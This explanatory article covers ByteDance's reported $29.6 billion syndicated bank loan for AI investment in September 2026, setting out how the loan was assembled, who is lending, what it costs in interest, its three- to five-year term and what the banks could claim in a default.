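# ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan for AI investment, September 2026

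## ByteDance and the loan in outline

In September 2026 ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok, obtained a $29.6 billion loan from nearly 30 Chinese, American, European and Singaporean banks. The loan runs for three years, with options to extend it for two more. ByteDance told the banks that the money was for general corporate purposes, a standard phrase in loan agreements that lets a borrower spend on almost any part of its business. Three people with direct knowledge of the matter told the news agency Reuters that the money would mainly support ByteDance's plans in artificial intelligence (AI), as Wu and Ngui reported in *ByteDance secures $29.6 billion loan in AI push, sources say* (2026). One of the three said that it would pay for projects outside China.

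ByteDance's loan is $29.6 billion, sometimes rounded to $30 billion. The rounded figure is easy to confuse with the total that banks had offered by 19 August, which was more than $30 billion, against the $20 billion ByteDance first sought. A Chinese relay of that news, 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获得超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), gave the larger sum in its headline as though ByteDance had already borrowed it. The company took a little less than the banks had offered. The loan comes to about 198.7 billion yuan, according to 财新网's *字节跳动获得296亿美元贷款* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news organisation Caixin.

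### The company

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012, with early help from Liang Rubo, whom he had met at a travel-search company. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, traces the business to Zhang's idea that software could learn from each person's behaviour and choose what to show them next, when most news apps still relied on editors. ByteDance first applied the idea to news, with the app Toutiao in 2012. It then applied it to short videos, with Douyin for China only in 2016 and TikTok for other countries in 2017. In November 2017 it bought Musical.ly, an app already popular with American teenagers, for about $1 billion, and merged it into TikTok the next year.

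Most of the company's income comes from advertising and from shopping inside the apps. It also runs the video editor CapCut, the office software Lark, and the AI chatbot Doubao, which had more than 150 million monthly users in China by mid-2025. Contrary Research puts ByteDance's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 at about $43 billion, slightly more than Meta's.

About 70% of ByteDance's revenue came from China in 2024, according to the same profile. The United States accounts for about 15% and Europe for about 5%. These shares are best read as estimates, since ByteDance publishes no financial statements. Although the company appears to earn most of its money in China, it has now borrowed dollars, reportedly to build abroad.

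ByteDance is privately held. Its owners include Chinese and foreign investment firms, among them HSG, formerly Sequoia China, and Zhang remained a key shareholder after he handed the chief executive role to Liang in 2021. Because the shares have no stock-market price, estimates of the company's value vary widely. In a recent internal memo, ByteDance raised the value of some employees' restricted stock units (shares promised to staff as part of their pay) by 5%, to $241.35 a share, according to 新浪财经's *知情人士：银团同意向字节跳动提供296亿美元贷款用于经营* (2026), a bulletin on the Chinese portal Sina. That price implies a company value above $400 billion. A private sale of shares earlier in 2026 had implied more than $600 billion. The loan is small by comparison, at about 7% of the lower figure and 5% of the higher, but ByteDance must repay it in cash, which a high valuation does not provide.

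ByteDance no longer runs TikTok's American business. A 2024 law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, had put the app at risk of a ban in the United States. On 22 January 2026 TikTok and the American authorities closed a deal that moved the business into a joint venture. ByteDance kept about 19.9%. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX took about 15% each, and other investors, including the family office of the computer maker Michael Dell, hold the remaining 35.1% or so. Most of the venture's seven board members are American. ByteDance still licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American data. ByteDance also keeps full control of TikTok in every other country.

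### Loan and computing terms

A syndicated loan is a loan that a group of banks provides on one set of terms, with each bank lending a part. If 30 banks split $29.6 billion evenly, each would lend a little under $1 billion, and no bank would risk losing the whole sum if the borrower failed. Two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan, are the coordinators, which means they design the loan, invite the other lenders and divide the amount among them. Bankers also call this an offshore loan, because ByteDance raised it outside mainland China and in a foreign currency.

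The loan is unsecured, which means that ByteDance has pledged no assets or shares and that only its promise to repay stands behind the debt. Had it pledged a data centre, for example, the banks could take the building and sell it after a default. As it is, they would have to press their claim alongside the company's other unsecured creditors. The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (2026) describes the revenue of TikTok and Douyin as the collateral, but this is a figure of speech: the banks expect that revenue to repay them and have no special right to it. (The verb "secures" in several headlines means only that ByteDance obtained the money.)

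Interest on the loan is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, plus a margin agreed between ByteDance and the banks. SOFR is a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government bonds, and it changes daily. The opening margin is reportedly 68 basis points, or 0.68 percentage points, so if SOFR were 4%, for example, ByteDance would pay 4.68%. Once the company has drawn the full $29.6 billion, each basis point costs it $2.96 million a year.

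Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips, not on wages or electricity bills. The reports describe ByteDance's AI spending in different ways. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) concerns capital expenditure, chiefly on data centres. 新浪财经 mentions AI research and development among the uses of the loan, and a good part of any research budget goes on salaries. A loan for general corporate purposes would cover both capital expenditure and salaries.

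An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. These are largely multiplications, and the chip does enormous numbers of them at once. Nvidia's B200 is one such chip. In training, the chips process data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model for users, such as when someone asks Doubao a question. A company does much of its training before it releases a model, but its inference bill grows with every question users ask. According to Contrary Research, ByteDance's Doubao models handled about 16.4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day by May 2025, roughly 137 times as many as a year earlier. Growth like that can use all of a data centre's capacity even if the company trains no new models.

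### How the loan became known

Almost everything publicly known about the loan comes from anonymous sources. The news agency Bloomberg published its first report, *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026), on 24 June, when ByteDance had only approached banks. Bloomberg reported the banks' offers in August and was the first to report the final sum, on Thursday 3 September.

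That afternoon the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经) published *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款* (2026). Yicai presented the news as something it had learned itself and credited no other outlet, but its main figures match Bloomberg's, so it is unclear whether it had a separate source. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) summarises Yicai in English, and The Next Web credits Bloomberg for the terms, so neither article independently confirms the figures.

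Reuters followed on 4 September, citing three sources. All three gave the amount and the number of banks, and expected AI to be the main use. Two described the options to extend. Only one said that the money would go to projects outside China, the claim that gives the loan much of its political interest. The Next Web linked the borrowing to a ByteDance data-centre cluster in Inner Mongolia, a region of China, but named no source for the link. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because borrowing for projects abroad leaves a company more of its own cash for projects at home.

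Reports also differ slightly on the number of lenders. Reuters reports nearly 30 banks, while The Next Web refers to "twenty-odd". The Reuters figure is more reliable because it came from people with direct knowledge of the deal. The Next Web may have taken the lower number from ByteDance's previous offshore loan, in 2024, which had around 20 lenders.

On 7 September, Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026) confirmed the amount, the three-year term and the two coordinators, citing its own source, whom it described as close to the company. This is useful support because Reuters did not disclose whether its sources worked for the borrower, the banks or neither.

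The outlets agree less on how far the deal had progressed. On 3 September the banks were still confirming their shares and nobody had signed. A day later Wu and Ngui wrote that ByteDance had "secured" the loan and, in the same article, that it would sign shortly. Caixin reported in Chinese on 7 September that ByteDance had already obtained the loan, but reported in English that evening that the company was still finalising it. On 16 September 新浪财经 reported that the banks had agreed earlier in the month to lend. None of these reports gives a signing date. "Secured" and "obtained" most likely describe the banks' commitments, which come before a contract is signed and before any money changes hands.

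ByteDance's spokesperson did not comment when Bloomberg asked about the loan in August, and Citigroup and JPMorgan declined to comment, according to 鞭牛士Bianews. ByteDance had not replied to Yicai by the time it published. Reuters got no immediate response from ByteDance or JPMorgan, and Citigroup again declined to comment. Neither ByteDance nor any of the banks appears to have publicly confirmed the loan since then.

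This kind of silence is normal for a private borrower, and the Reuters sources asked for anonymity because the information was confidential. But it leaves outsiders dependent on people who may have a stake in the deal. Anyone who helped arrange the loan would want it to look popular, so claims of an overwhelming response from lenders deserve more caution than the $29.6 billion figure, which Reuters and Caixin each confirmed through their own sources.

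## How the banks were assembled and the loan grew

ByteDance first asked banks for $20 billion, and about ten weeks later they had committed $29.6 billion. A syndicated loan usually comes together in five steps. The borrower gives one or more banks a mandate to arrange the loan, those banks invite others, the invited banks place orders, the arrangers allocate the loan among them, and all the parties sign. The borrower can draw the money only after signing. Press reports cover ByteDance's loan as far as the allocation.

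### From first talks to allocation

At the mandate stage, the borrower chooses its arranging banks and agrees on an outline with them, including the amount, the margin and the tenor (the time until the company must repay). The earliest dated report of ByteDance's request is Tsui (2026), *ByteDance seeks $20bn new money loan*, published on 23 June by 9fin, a debt-market news service. "New money" means that a loan adds to the company's debt rather than replacing an older loan. A day later, *ByteDance seeking US$20 bil in its largest-ever offshore loan*, by Lee, Li and Lindberg of Bloomberg, described the talks as preliminary. Their sources already expected a three-year tenor with an option to extend it to five, but said it was unclear how ByteDance would use the funds. The claim that the money was for AI projects abroad came only in September, from Reuters.

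Arranging banks sometimes underwrite a loan, meaning they promise to lend the whole amount themselves and keep whatever they cannot pass on to other lenders. No outlet has described Citigroup or JPMorgan as underwriting this one, so the $20 billion was probably a target that ByteDance could not be sure of reaching until other banks had responded.

Banks received invitations in July, when ByteDance launched the loan, according to 鞭牛士Bianews. An invited bank normally receives the proposed terms and confidential information about the borrower, and its credit committee then decides whether to lend and how much. This step matters more than usual because ByteDance publishes no accounts. The Next Web pointed out that the lenders have now seen financial details that ByteDance keeps from the public and most regulators.

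The coordinators sorted the lenders into three tiers. A bank that offered at least $1 billion would become a "mandated lead arranger and bookrunner", the highest title. One that offered at least $500 million would become a "mandated lead arranger", and banks offering less could join in a third tier. The titles are largely a matter of prestige, since the two coordinators do most of the arranging. But banks use them to advertise themselves to other borrowers, and borrowers often pay larger upfront fees to banks in the higher tiers. A bank considering an $800 million loan would therefore have had some reason to offer $1 billion.

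Banks had until 19 August to place their orders. By the evening of 18 August they had offered more than $30 billion, according to CFi.CN's *字节跳动AI扩张获超300亿贷款认购订单* (2026). The terms included an option to increase the loan, but ByteDance had not yet decided whether to use it. If it had kept to $20 billion, the coordinators would have had to cut the banks' offers by about a third on average. By borrowing $29.6 billion, it accepted nearly everything on offer, unless banks offered much more on the last day. No outlet has reported the final total of orders.

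A bank that expects the coordinators to reduce its share may ask for more than it wants, so orders can exaggerate demand for a loan. In this case the cut was small, and the banks apparently had to commit to lending almost all of what they had offered. The $29.6 billion loan is better evidence of their willingness to lend than the $30 billion of orders.

Allocation of the loan was still under way on 6 September, when a person close to ByteDance told Caixin that banks were returning signed confirmations of their shares.

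No outlet appears to have reported by early December that ByteDance had signed the loan or drawn the money. The parties have probably signed, since each bank had only to confirm an amount it had already offered, and the collapse of so large a deal would have been hard to keep quiet among nearly 30 banks. Even if they have, it would be premature to say that ByteDance has received or spent the $29.6 billion, because a company can draw a signed loan later or in parts if the contract allows.

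### Who is lending

Chinese banks are reportedly providing more than 60% of the loan, or more than $17.7 billion. The American, European and Singaporean banks are together providing less than $11.9 billion.

The average share is about $1 billion, the same as the minimum for the top tier, so if some banks joined in the lower tiers, others must be lending a good deal more. For example, if ten of 30 banks lent $400 million each, the other 20 would have to lend an average of $1.28 billion to reach the total. The actual distribution is unknown, as is the number of Chinese banks. If Chinese banks made up half of a group of 30, their average share would be at least $1.18 billion, compared with at most $790 million for the others.

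Reliable reports name only Citigroup and JPMorgan as participants. Coordinators normally lend as well as arrange, but neither bank has disclosed an amount. Goldman Sachs, which helped coordinate ByteDance's previous offshore loan, is not reported as a coordinator this time, but it may still be a lender.

### ByteDance's earlier loans

ByteDance had borrowed from international banks at least three times before 2026, and each loan was at least twice the size of the previous one.

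| Year | Amount | Earlier target | Lenders | Leading banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.335 billion | Unknown | At least 12 | Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Bank of China, CMB Wing Lung Bank |
| 2021 | $5 billion | $4–5 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024 | $10.8 billion | $9.5 billion | About 20 | Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan |
| 2026 | $29.6 billion | $20 billion | Nearly 30 | Citigroup, JPMorgan |

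The 2019 loan was ByteDance's first from a syndicate, and Wall Street banks dominated the lenders, according to *TikTok owner gets a US$1.3bil loan from Wall Street*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. Besides the four lead banks, the lenders included Bank of America, Barclays, Citigroup, HSBC, JPMorgan, UBS, China Everbright Bank and China Merchants Bank. Young companies rarely borrowed so much in Asia, where banks preferred to lend to mature businesses with physical assets. Investors had valued ByteDance at $75 billion a few months earlier.

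ByteDance then discussed a loan of $4 billion to $5 billion, according to the technology news site The Information. Its sources said a share listing appeared unlikely that year and that ByteDance wanted to take advantage of low interest rates. The talks almost certainly led to the $5 billion loan that Lee and colleagues date to 2021, since the amounts match and both accounts concern a syndicated loan. The 2021 loan had two tranches, or parts, which can carry different terms.

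More than half of the money under discussion was to repay existing debt. Even at the smaller loan size of $4 billion, that would be more than $2 billion, while the 2019 loan was only $1.335 billion. ByteDance must therefore have had other debts, or expected to have them by the time it drew the new loan. The rest of the money was for staff, marketing and computing power in the United States, Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. ByteDance was thus already considering bank loans to pay for computing abroad in 2021, about five years before the present loan, although computing was then one item among several.

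The third loan also grew during syndication. The Star's *ByteDance taps banks for $9.5 billion Asia dollar corporate loan, sources say* reported that two people told Reuters on 2 September 2024 that ByteDance was seeking $9.5 billion. Banks offered more, and ByteDance raised the amount to $10.8 billion, according to The Edge Singapore's *ByteDance to sign US$10.8 bil corporate loan in Asian record*. It was then the largest dollar loan to a company in Asia outside Japan. The increase was about 14%, compared with 48% in 2026, and banks lent an average of about $540 million each, roughly half the 2026 figure. The 2026 loan was nearly three times as large but had only about 50% more lenders, so ByteDance obtained it mainly by persuading banks to lend more each.

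ByteDance's new borrowing has grown more than the loan totals show. The company used part of the 2024 loan to refinance the $5 billion it borrowed in 2021. If it refinanced all of that, only $5.8 billion of the 2024 loan was new money. The reports from June 2026 describe the entire current loan as new money, which would add about five times as much to ByteDance's debt as the 2024 loan did.

### Why the banks wanted to lend

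None of the lenders has publicly said why it joined the 2026 loan. The best evidence comes from data on the Asian loan market and from what bankers said about lending to ByteDance in 2019.

The clearest reason is that banks had few other chances to lend on this scale. Lending in dollars, euros and yen in Asia and the Pacific outside Japan totalled $61 billion in 2026 up to 24 June, the lowest for that part of the year in 16 years. That was 20% less than in the same period of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures reported by Lee and colleagues. They called ByteDance's proposed loan a rare bright spot for banks in the region, along with a larger loan to SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. At its final size, ByteDance's loan equals almost half of the $61 billion total.

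The fall in lending could mean that banks had too few borrowers or that they had become more cautious. But they offered ByteDance 50% more than it first wanted, at a lower margin than in 2024, which cautious banks would be unlikely to do. Their behaviour fits better with a surplus of money and a shortage of large, creditworthy borrowers.

The same condition helped ByteDance in September 2024, when the Asian loan market had plenty of cash and few deals, according to TechNode Global, citing Bloomberg. ByteDance was eager to take advantage of it. The lenders seem to have been equally eager, but this is an inference from the extra money they offered.

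Banks may also hope to win other business from ByteDance. *'You Can't Not Be There'* (Zhong and Tse, 2019) reported that Wall Street banks were lending to Chinese startups in the hope of later managing their share listings. Fees for managing a listing can be far larger than the income from a loan. Banks charged 5% to 6% of the value of the shares sold in initial public offerings in the United States and 2% to 3% in Hong Kong, with lower rates for some large offerings. Morgan Stanley helped arrange a $1.1 billion loan for the ride-hailing company Uber and earned $41 million from its listing about a year later.

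In 2019, Benjamin Ng, then Citigroup's head of loan syndication in the Asia-Pacific region, told Zhong and Tse that the returns on such loans were "usually acceptable" because the companies tended to have little debt and the bank expected to sell them other services later. His remark is unusually direct evidence of a lender's reasoning, and Citigroup is one of the two banks now coordinating ByteDance's loan, but he was speaking about Chinese startups in general.

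At a margin of 68 basis points, a bank that lends ByteDance $1 billion earns $6.8 million a year above SOFR, before its own costs and excluding any upfront fee. If ByteDance sold $10 billion of shares in Hong Kong and paid 2% in fees, the banks managing the sale would share $200 million. But bankers have been waiting for this listing since at least 2019, and Lee and colleagues wrote in June that ByteDance had given few signs of being in a hurry to go public. The prospect of a listing is therefore a plausible but distant motive for lending in 2026, and probably a weaker one for banks with little chance of managing the sale. Ng also mentioned trade finance, which does not depend on a listing, and banks may hope to handle ByteDance's payments, deposits and currency trades.

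In 2019 ByteDance also offered banks with these hopes a margin of 280 basis points over Libor, the benchmark that banks used for dollar loans before SOFR. The average for five-year syndicated loans to Chinese borrowers that year was 145. Banks no longer receive a premium of that kind from ByteDance, so they must now be giving more weight to its ability to repay, the prospect of other business, or the lack of better uses for their money.

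ByteDance's standing as a borrower must have mattered a good deal to the banks, although the evidence is mostly indirect. By 2026 it was a far larger company than at the time of its first loan, and it had borrowed from many of the big international banks before. It was also less exposed to the dispute over TikTok. When banks lent it $10.8 billion in 2024, ByteDance was facing calls in the United States to sell the app, and they still offered more than it had asked for. The joint venture of January 2026 removed much of that uncertainty, though ByteDance gave up most of the American business. No banker has cited the joint venture as a reason for lending, but a credit committee would have had to consider it.

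Rivalry between banks may have added to the demand. Vey-Sern Ling, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Zhong and Tse that if a competitor was lending to such companies, "you can't not be there". In 2026 the tiers would have increased this pressure, because other banks could tell from a bank's title roughly how much it had lent.

### The Chinese majority and the state

No outlet has reported that the Chinese government guaranteed the loan or instructed banks to lend. The loan may still look like government support for ByteDance's AI plans, because it comes mostly from Chinese banks and the state controls the country's largest ones. A guarantee, an instruction, or a price that commercial lenders would have refused would be stronger evidence of state backing.

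The price is also evidence that the loan was not simply a subsidy. Apart from any differences in upfront fees, the American, European and Singaporean banks agreed to lend up to $11.9 billion on the same terms as the Chinese banks. They would have had little reason to do so if the margin had made sense only as a favour to Beijing. Still, the Chinese banks' money may have helped ByteDance get a lower margin than it could have negotiated with the foreign banks alone.

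Chinese banks mattered to the size of the loan. Foreign banks' share would not have covered the original $20 billion target, and it is only slightly larger than the entire 2024 loan, to which Chinese banks also contributed. Without Chinese banks, ByteDance would probably have had to borrow much less, offer foreign banks better terms or find another source of dollars.

State-controlled Chinese banks also lend to foreign companies in which Beijing has no obvious interest. In March 2023 Bank of China joined a $5.25 billion credit line for the Walt Disney Company, according to *Bank of China contributes to $5.25 billion USD 364-day syndicated revolving credit*, a record from AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese finance abroad. Agricultural Bank of China also joined, according to a separate AidData entry. AidData lists each bank's commitment as about $202 million, exactly one twenty-sixth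 of the total, so the figure is probably an estimate made by dividing the credit line evenly among 26 lenders.

The Disney loan shows that a Chinese state bank can join a syndicate for ordinary commercial reasons, but it does not explain why Chinese banks would provide most of ByteDance's loan, a much larger commitment. The reasons for that may also be commercial. Chinese banks know Douyin first-hand and can expect more business from ByteDance in China, while American banks may prefer to limit their lending to a company at the centre of disputes between Washington and Beijing. These explanations are inferences, and official encouragement could also have contributed. The Chinese government could probably have discouraged its own banks from lending, so their participation suggests that it did not object to the loan, but does not show that it arranged the money.

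Bank of China, a state-controlled lender that helped lead the 2019 loan, also had a financial interest in ByteDance through its investment arm, an early shareholder. The investment arm sold a block of shares to the Chinese venture firm Capital Today in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025). It had initially priced the block at about $200 million, based on a company value of $360 billion. The block was therefore less than 0.06% of ByteDance, too small to have given the bank any real say in the company. No outlet has confirmed that Bank of China is lending in 2026.

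## What the loan costs, when it falls due and what stands behind it

If ByteDance draws the whole loan, it will pay about $1.3 billion a year in interest at the SOFR of early September 2026. Only about $200 million of this is the margin, the part ByteDance negotiated. The rest depends on SOFR, which has risen since the banks agreed to lend.

### The interest bill

The interest on a dollar loan for any period normally follows this formula:

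interest = principal × (SOFR + margin) × days ÷ 360

The principal is the money ByteDance has drawn and not yet repaid. Dollar lenders conventionally divide the annual rate by 360 to get the daily rate. Because they charge it for all 365 days, a borrower pays about 1.4% more interest in a year than the stated rate implies.

Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion* gives an opening margin of 68 basis points, compared with 85 on the 2024 loan. The Next Web has the same figures, but both outlets took them from Bloomberg, so the comparison depends on Bloomberg's sources. On $29.6 billion over 360 days, a margin of 68 basis points costs about $201 million and one of 85 would cost about $252 million, so the lower margin saves ByteDance about $50 million a year.

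The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates SOFR from actual overnight loans and publishes it each business day. The rate was 3.65% on 13 March, according to the New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* (2026), and 3.65% again on 21 August, two weeks before the loan became public, according to MNI's *US 21 AUG SECURED OVERNIGHT FINANCING RATE 3.65% (+2BP VS PRIOR)* (2026). On 3 September the Federal Reserve's target range for short-term rates, which largely determines SOFR, was still 3.50% to 3.75%, according to 朱 (2026) in the daily market bulletin *华尔街见闻早餐FM-Radio*. A SOFR of 3.65% is therefore a reasonable estimate for early September.

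Adding the margin gives a rate of 4.33%. If the loan were fully drawn, ByteDance would pay about $324 million in interest for a 91-day quarter and $1.30 billion for a 365-day year. The table shows that yearly interest at other levels of SOFR.

| SOFR | Basis for the figure | Interest at 68 basis points | Interest at 85 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.65% | Estimate for early September 2026 | $1.30 billion | $1.35 billion |
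| 4.02% | 1 December 2026 | $1.41 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 4.65% | One point above early September | $1.60 billion | $1.65 billion |
| 5.40% | Record high, December 2023 | $1.82 billion | $1.88 billion |

Trading Economics' data page *United States Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR)* (2026) gives the record high, and EconoTimes' *SOFR at 4.02%; January 2027 Hike Priced at 59.5%* (2026) gives the December figure.

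SOFR rose mainly because the Federal Reserve raised its target range. The Fed's increase on 16 September was its first in three years and came about two weeks after the first reports of the final loan (Revell, 2026, *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*). By 1 December the rise in SOFR had added about $111 million to the yearly cost of a fully drawn loan, more than twice what ByteDance saves from its lower margin.

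A rise of one percentage point in interest rates would add about $300 million a year to the interest on the loan. Such a rise is realistic, since at the end of September traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates by about another 0.9 points over 12 months, according to 新浪财经's *美元录得3月份以来最佳单月表现 美联储抗通胀立场推升利率预期* (2026).

Day-to-day movements in SOFR matter much less. It rose from 3.94% on 24 November to 4.03% on 30 November, when dealers cut back their lending for the month-end and investors paid for new US government debt. *Fed Standing Repo Usage Hits Highest Since December 2025* (Cloud Y, 2026) describes both pressures. On the full loan, the extra 0.09 percentage points would cost ByteDance about $74,000 a day.

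Most loan contracts also smooth out such jumps. Some average SOFR over the interest period with daily compounding, much like the 30-day average in FRED, a US central bank database (*30-Day Average SOFR (SOFR30DAYAVG)*, 2026). Others use Term SOFR, a forward-looking benchmark that the exchange operator CME Group derives from SOFR futures, and set the rate at the start of each interest period. It is unclear which method ByteDance's contract uses, but the difference over a full year should be small unless rates move sharply.

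ByteDance may not bear the whole cost of a rise in rates. It could enter an interest-rate swap, a contract in which it pays a bank a fixed rate and receives a rate linked to SOFR. Any dollars it keeps on deposit would also earn more interest. Neither its hedging nor its dollar holdings are public, so the $300 million is best read as the extra interest on the loan before any such offsets.

### The opening margin and the fees

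The word "opening" suggests that the margin can change during the life of the loan. Many contracts include a margin grid, a table that sets the margin according to the borrower's credit rating or its debt relative to earnings. Others raise the margin after a set date, often when the borrower extends the loan. Reports of ByteDance's loan do not say whether either applies. If the margin rose by 15 basis points in the fourth year, for example, ByteDance would pay about $45 million more that year.

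Banks usually also receive an upfront fee when they join a syndicate, and the size of ByteDance's fees is unknown. If it paid an average of 0.30%, the total would be about $89 million, equivalent to an extra 10 basis points a year over three years. A difference in fees could therefore cancel much of the 17-basis-point fall in the margin since 2024, or add to it, so the reported figures aren't enough to calculate how much ByteDance's full cost of borrowing has fallen.

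The cost also depends on when ByteDance draws the money. A borrower pays no interest on undrawn money, but it usually pays a commitment fee to keep it available, often around a third of the margin. If ByteDance drew half the loan and paid 35% of the margin on the rest, it would owe about $650 million in interest and $36 million in commitment fees over a year. Drawing the money in stages would make sense if the data centres take years to build.

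### Three years, or up to five

If the parties signed the contract in the autumn of 2026, the loan falls due in the autumn of 2029, or in 2031 if ByteDance extends it for the full two years. The 2024 loan had the same term and possible extension, according to The Star. ByteDance and its banks seem to have reused those terms, so the three-year term is probably weak evidence of how soon they expect AI projects to pay for themselves.

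Extension options usually take one of two forms. In one, the borrower alone decides whether to extend. It gives notice before the loan falls due, confirms that it is not in default and sometimes pays a fee, and the banks must then keep lending. The Walt Disney Company had an option of this general kind in 2013, when 29 banks lent it $1.5 billion for 364 days and gave it the right to extend the loan for another year, according to AidData.

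In the other form, the borrower requests an extension and each bank decides for itself. Banks that refuse get their money back on the original date, unless the borrower finds other lenders to replace them. If banks holding 20% of ByteDance's loan refused, the company would have to repay $5.9 billion after three years and could keep the remaining $23.7 billion for longer.

Reuters and Bloomberg both reported that ByteDance's loan can run for up to five years, but not whose consent an extension requires. This would matter most if ByteDance were in financial difficulty. Extending the loan without the banks' consent would give it up to two more years to recover, provided it had not already defaulted, but an option that required their consent might be worth little because they would have good reason to want their money back. It is also unclear whether ByteDance could take the two years together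 or would have to request them one at a time.

The repayment schedule is also unknown. Large companies often repay the full amount borrowed at the end of the term, which bankers call a bullet. If ByteDance does this, it will pay roughly $3.9 billion in interest over three years at the September rate, then repay $29.6 billion on one day. Repaying in instalments would reduce both the interest and the final payment.

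Few companies save up the whole amount of a bullet repayment. Most refinance, which means they take out a new loan to repay the old one. ByteDance did this with part of its 2024 loan.

Refinancing $29.6 billion would be harder. ByteDance would need to persuade about as many banks to lend about as much again, whatever the conditions at the time. It could manage a higher margin, since one extra percentage point would cost about $300 million a year. A shortage of willing lenders would be much more serious, because ByteDance would have to cover the shortfall from its own cash or by selling shares, bonds or assets. Most borrowers therefore start talks a year or more before the due date.

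If ByteDance extended its 2024 loan to the full five years, that loan would probably fall due in late 2029 or soon after, close to the first due date of the 2026 loan. The two loans total $40.4 billion. ByteDance could keep the due dates apart by extending the 2026 loan or repaying the 2024 loan earlier, and it may already have repaid some of that loan. The option to extend makes refinancing easier only if ByteDance uses it to spread out its due dates.

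### What the banks could claim in a default

A default is a breach of the contract, such as a missed payment, that normally lets the banks cancel any money not yet drawn and demand immediate repayment of the outstanding balance. If the borrower cannot pay, the banks may agree to new terms, sue, or ask a court to put the company into insolvency proceedings. How much they recover depends heavily on whether they hold collateral.

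Suppose a company has assets worth $20 billion and owes $30 billion to banks and $10 billion to other creditors. If all the debt is unsecured and ranks equally, every creditor recovers 50 cents on the dollar, so the banks receive $15 billion and the others $5 billion. If the company had pledged one of its assets, a $12 billion data centre, to the banks, they would take that $12 billion first. The remaining $8 billion would be shared in proportion to what was still owed, which is $18 billion to the banks and $10 billion to the others. The banks would end up with about $17.1 billion and the others with about $2.9 billion.

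ByteDance's banks hold no collateral. Unsecured lenders usually protect themselves through promises in the contract, called covenants. One common covenant limits the borrower's debt to a multiple of its yearly earnings. Another, the negative pledge, bars the borrower from giving collateral to other lenders, with some exceptions. Without a negative pledge, ByteDance could later pledge its best assets to another lender and leave the banks with a weaker claim. Contracts usually also require the borrower to send the banks its accounts, and treat a default on its other large debts as a default on the loan.

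None of these terms is public for ByteDance's loan. Privacy is part of the appeal of bank loans. Andrew Ashman, then head of Asia-Pacific loan syndication at Barclays, said in Fortune (2019) that Chinese startups liked loans because they could arrange them quickly with few public disclosures. ByteDance's contract probably includes a negative pledge and a clause ranking the loan equally with its other unsecured debt, because both are standard. Whether it also limits ByteDance's debt is harder to guess, because strong borrowers can sometimes refuse such limits.

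The syndicate's make-up would matter if ByteDance broke a covenant. Standard contracts in Asia let lenders with two-thirds of the loan decide whether to waive a breach or demand repayment. Chinese banks reportedly hold more than 60%, so together they could block any such decision. Unless they hold at least two-thirds, they would need some foreign banks' support to make one. Under a simple-majority rule, which is more common in American contracts, they could decide without the foreign banks.

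### Which ByteDance company owes the money

ByteDance is a group of many companies, and it is not publicly known which of them is the borrower in 2026. It could be the parent, ByteDance Ltd, a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands, or a subsidiary that the parent set up to raise money. TechNode Global referred to ByteDance Ltd in its report on the 2024 loan, but news reports often use a parent's name for a whole group, so this is weak evidence even about the earlier loan.

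The answer affects what the banks could recover, because a holding company's main assets are its shares in other companies. If a subsidiary fails, its assets go first to its own creditors, and its shareholders receive only what is left. Lenders to the holding company are therefore repaid from those assets only after the subsidiary's creditors, an arrangement known as structural subordination, even if every contract describes the debt as unsecured and equal.

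Suppose a holding company borrows $6 billion from banks. It owns one subsidiary, which has assets of $10 billion and owes $7 billion to its own creditors. If both companies fail, the subsidiary's creditors receive their $7 billion in full. The remaining $3 billion goes to the holding company, so its banks recover 50 cents on the dollar.

If the subsidiary guaranteed the loan, the banks could claim their $6 billion directly from it, alongside its other creditors. Creditors with claims totaling $13 billion would share $10 billion of assets, and each would recover about 77 cents on the dollar. The banks would receive $4.6 billion instead of $3 billion, at the expense of the subsidiary's other creditors.

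The creditors of ByteDance's subsidiaries could include suppliers, staff, tax authorities, local banks and the owners of data centres where the group has agreed to rent capacity. If a financing subsidiary took the loan and only the parent guaranteed it, the lenders would still rank behind these creditors. The lenders would be in a better position if the companies that run Douyin and TikTok had also guaranteed the loan, but it is not known whether any did.

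Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so groups with foreign investors commonly control their licensed Chinese companies through contracts rather than shares. A lender to such a group's Cayman Islands parent would depend partly on those contracts to recover money from the Chinese business. Since ByteDance earns most of its revenue in China, this could weaken the banks' position more than the lack of a pledged data centre. It would matter only if ByteDance stopped paying, which the banks evidently considered unlikely.

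### What "general corporate purposes" allows

ByteDance could spend a loan for general corporate purposes on data centres, chips, engineers' pay, acquisitions, share buybacks or debt repayment. The contract probably forbids some uses, such as payments that would break sanctions or anti-corruption laws, and covenants may limit others. But ByteDance would not normally need the banks' approval to move money from one lawful project to another.

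The phrase "general corporate purposes" is common among borrowers with no connection to AI. Disney took out a loan in 2013 to support its short-term borrowing in the bond market and for "other general corporate purposes", according to AidData. Under standard contracts, the banks have no duty to check how the borrower spends the money.

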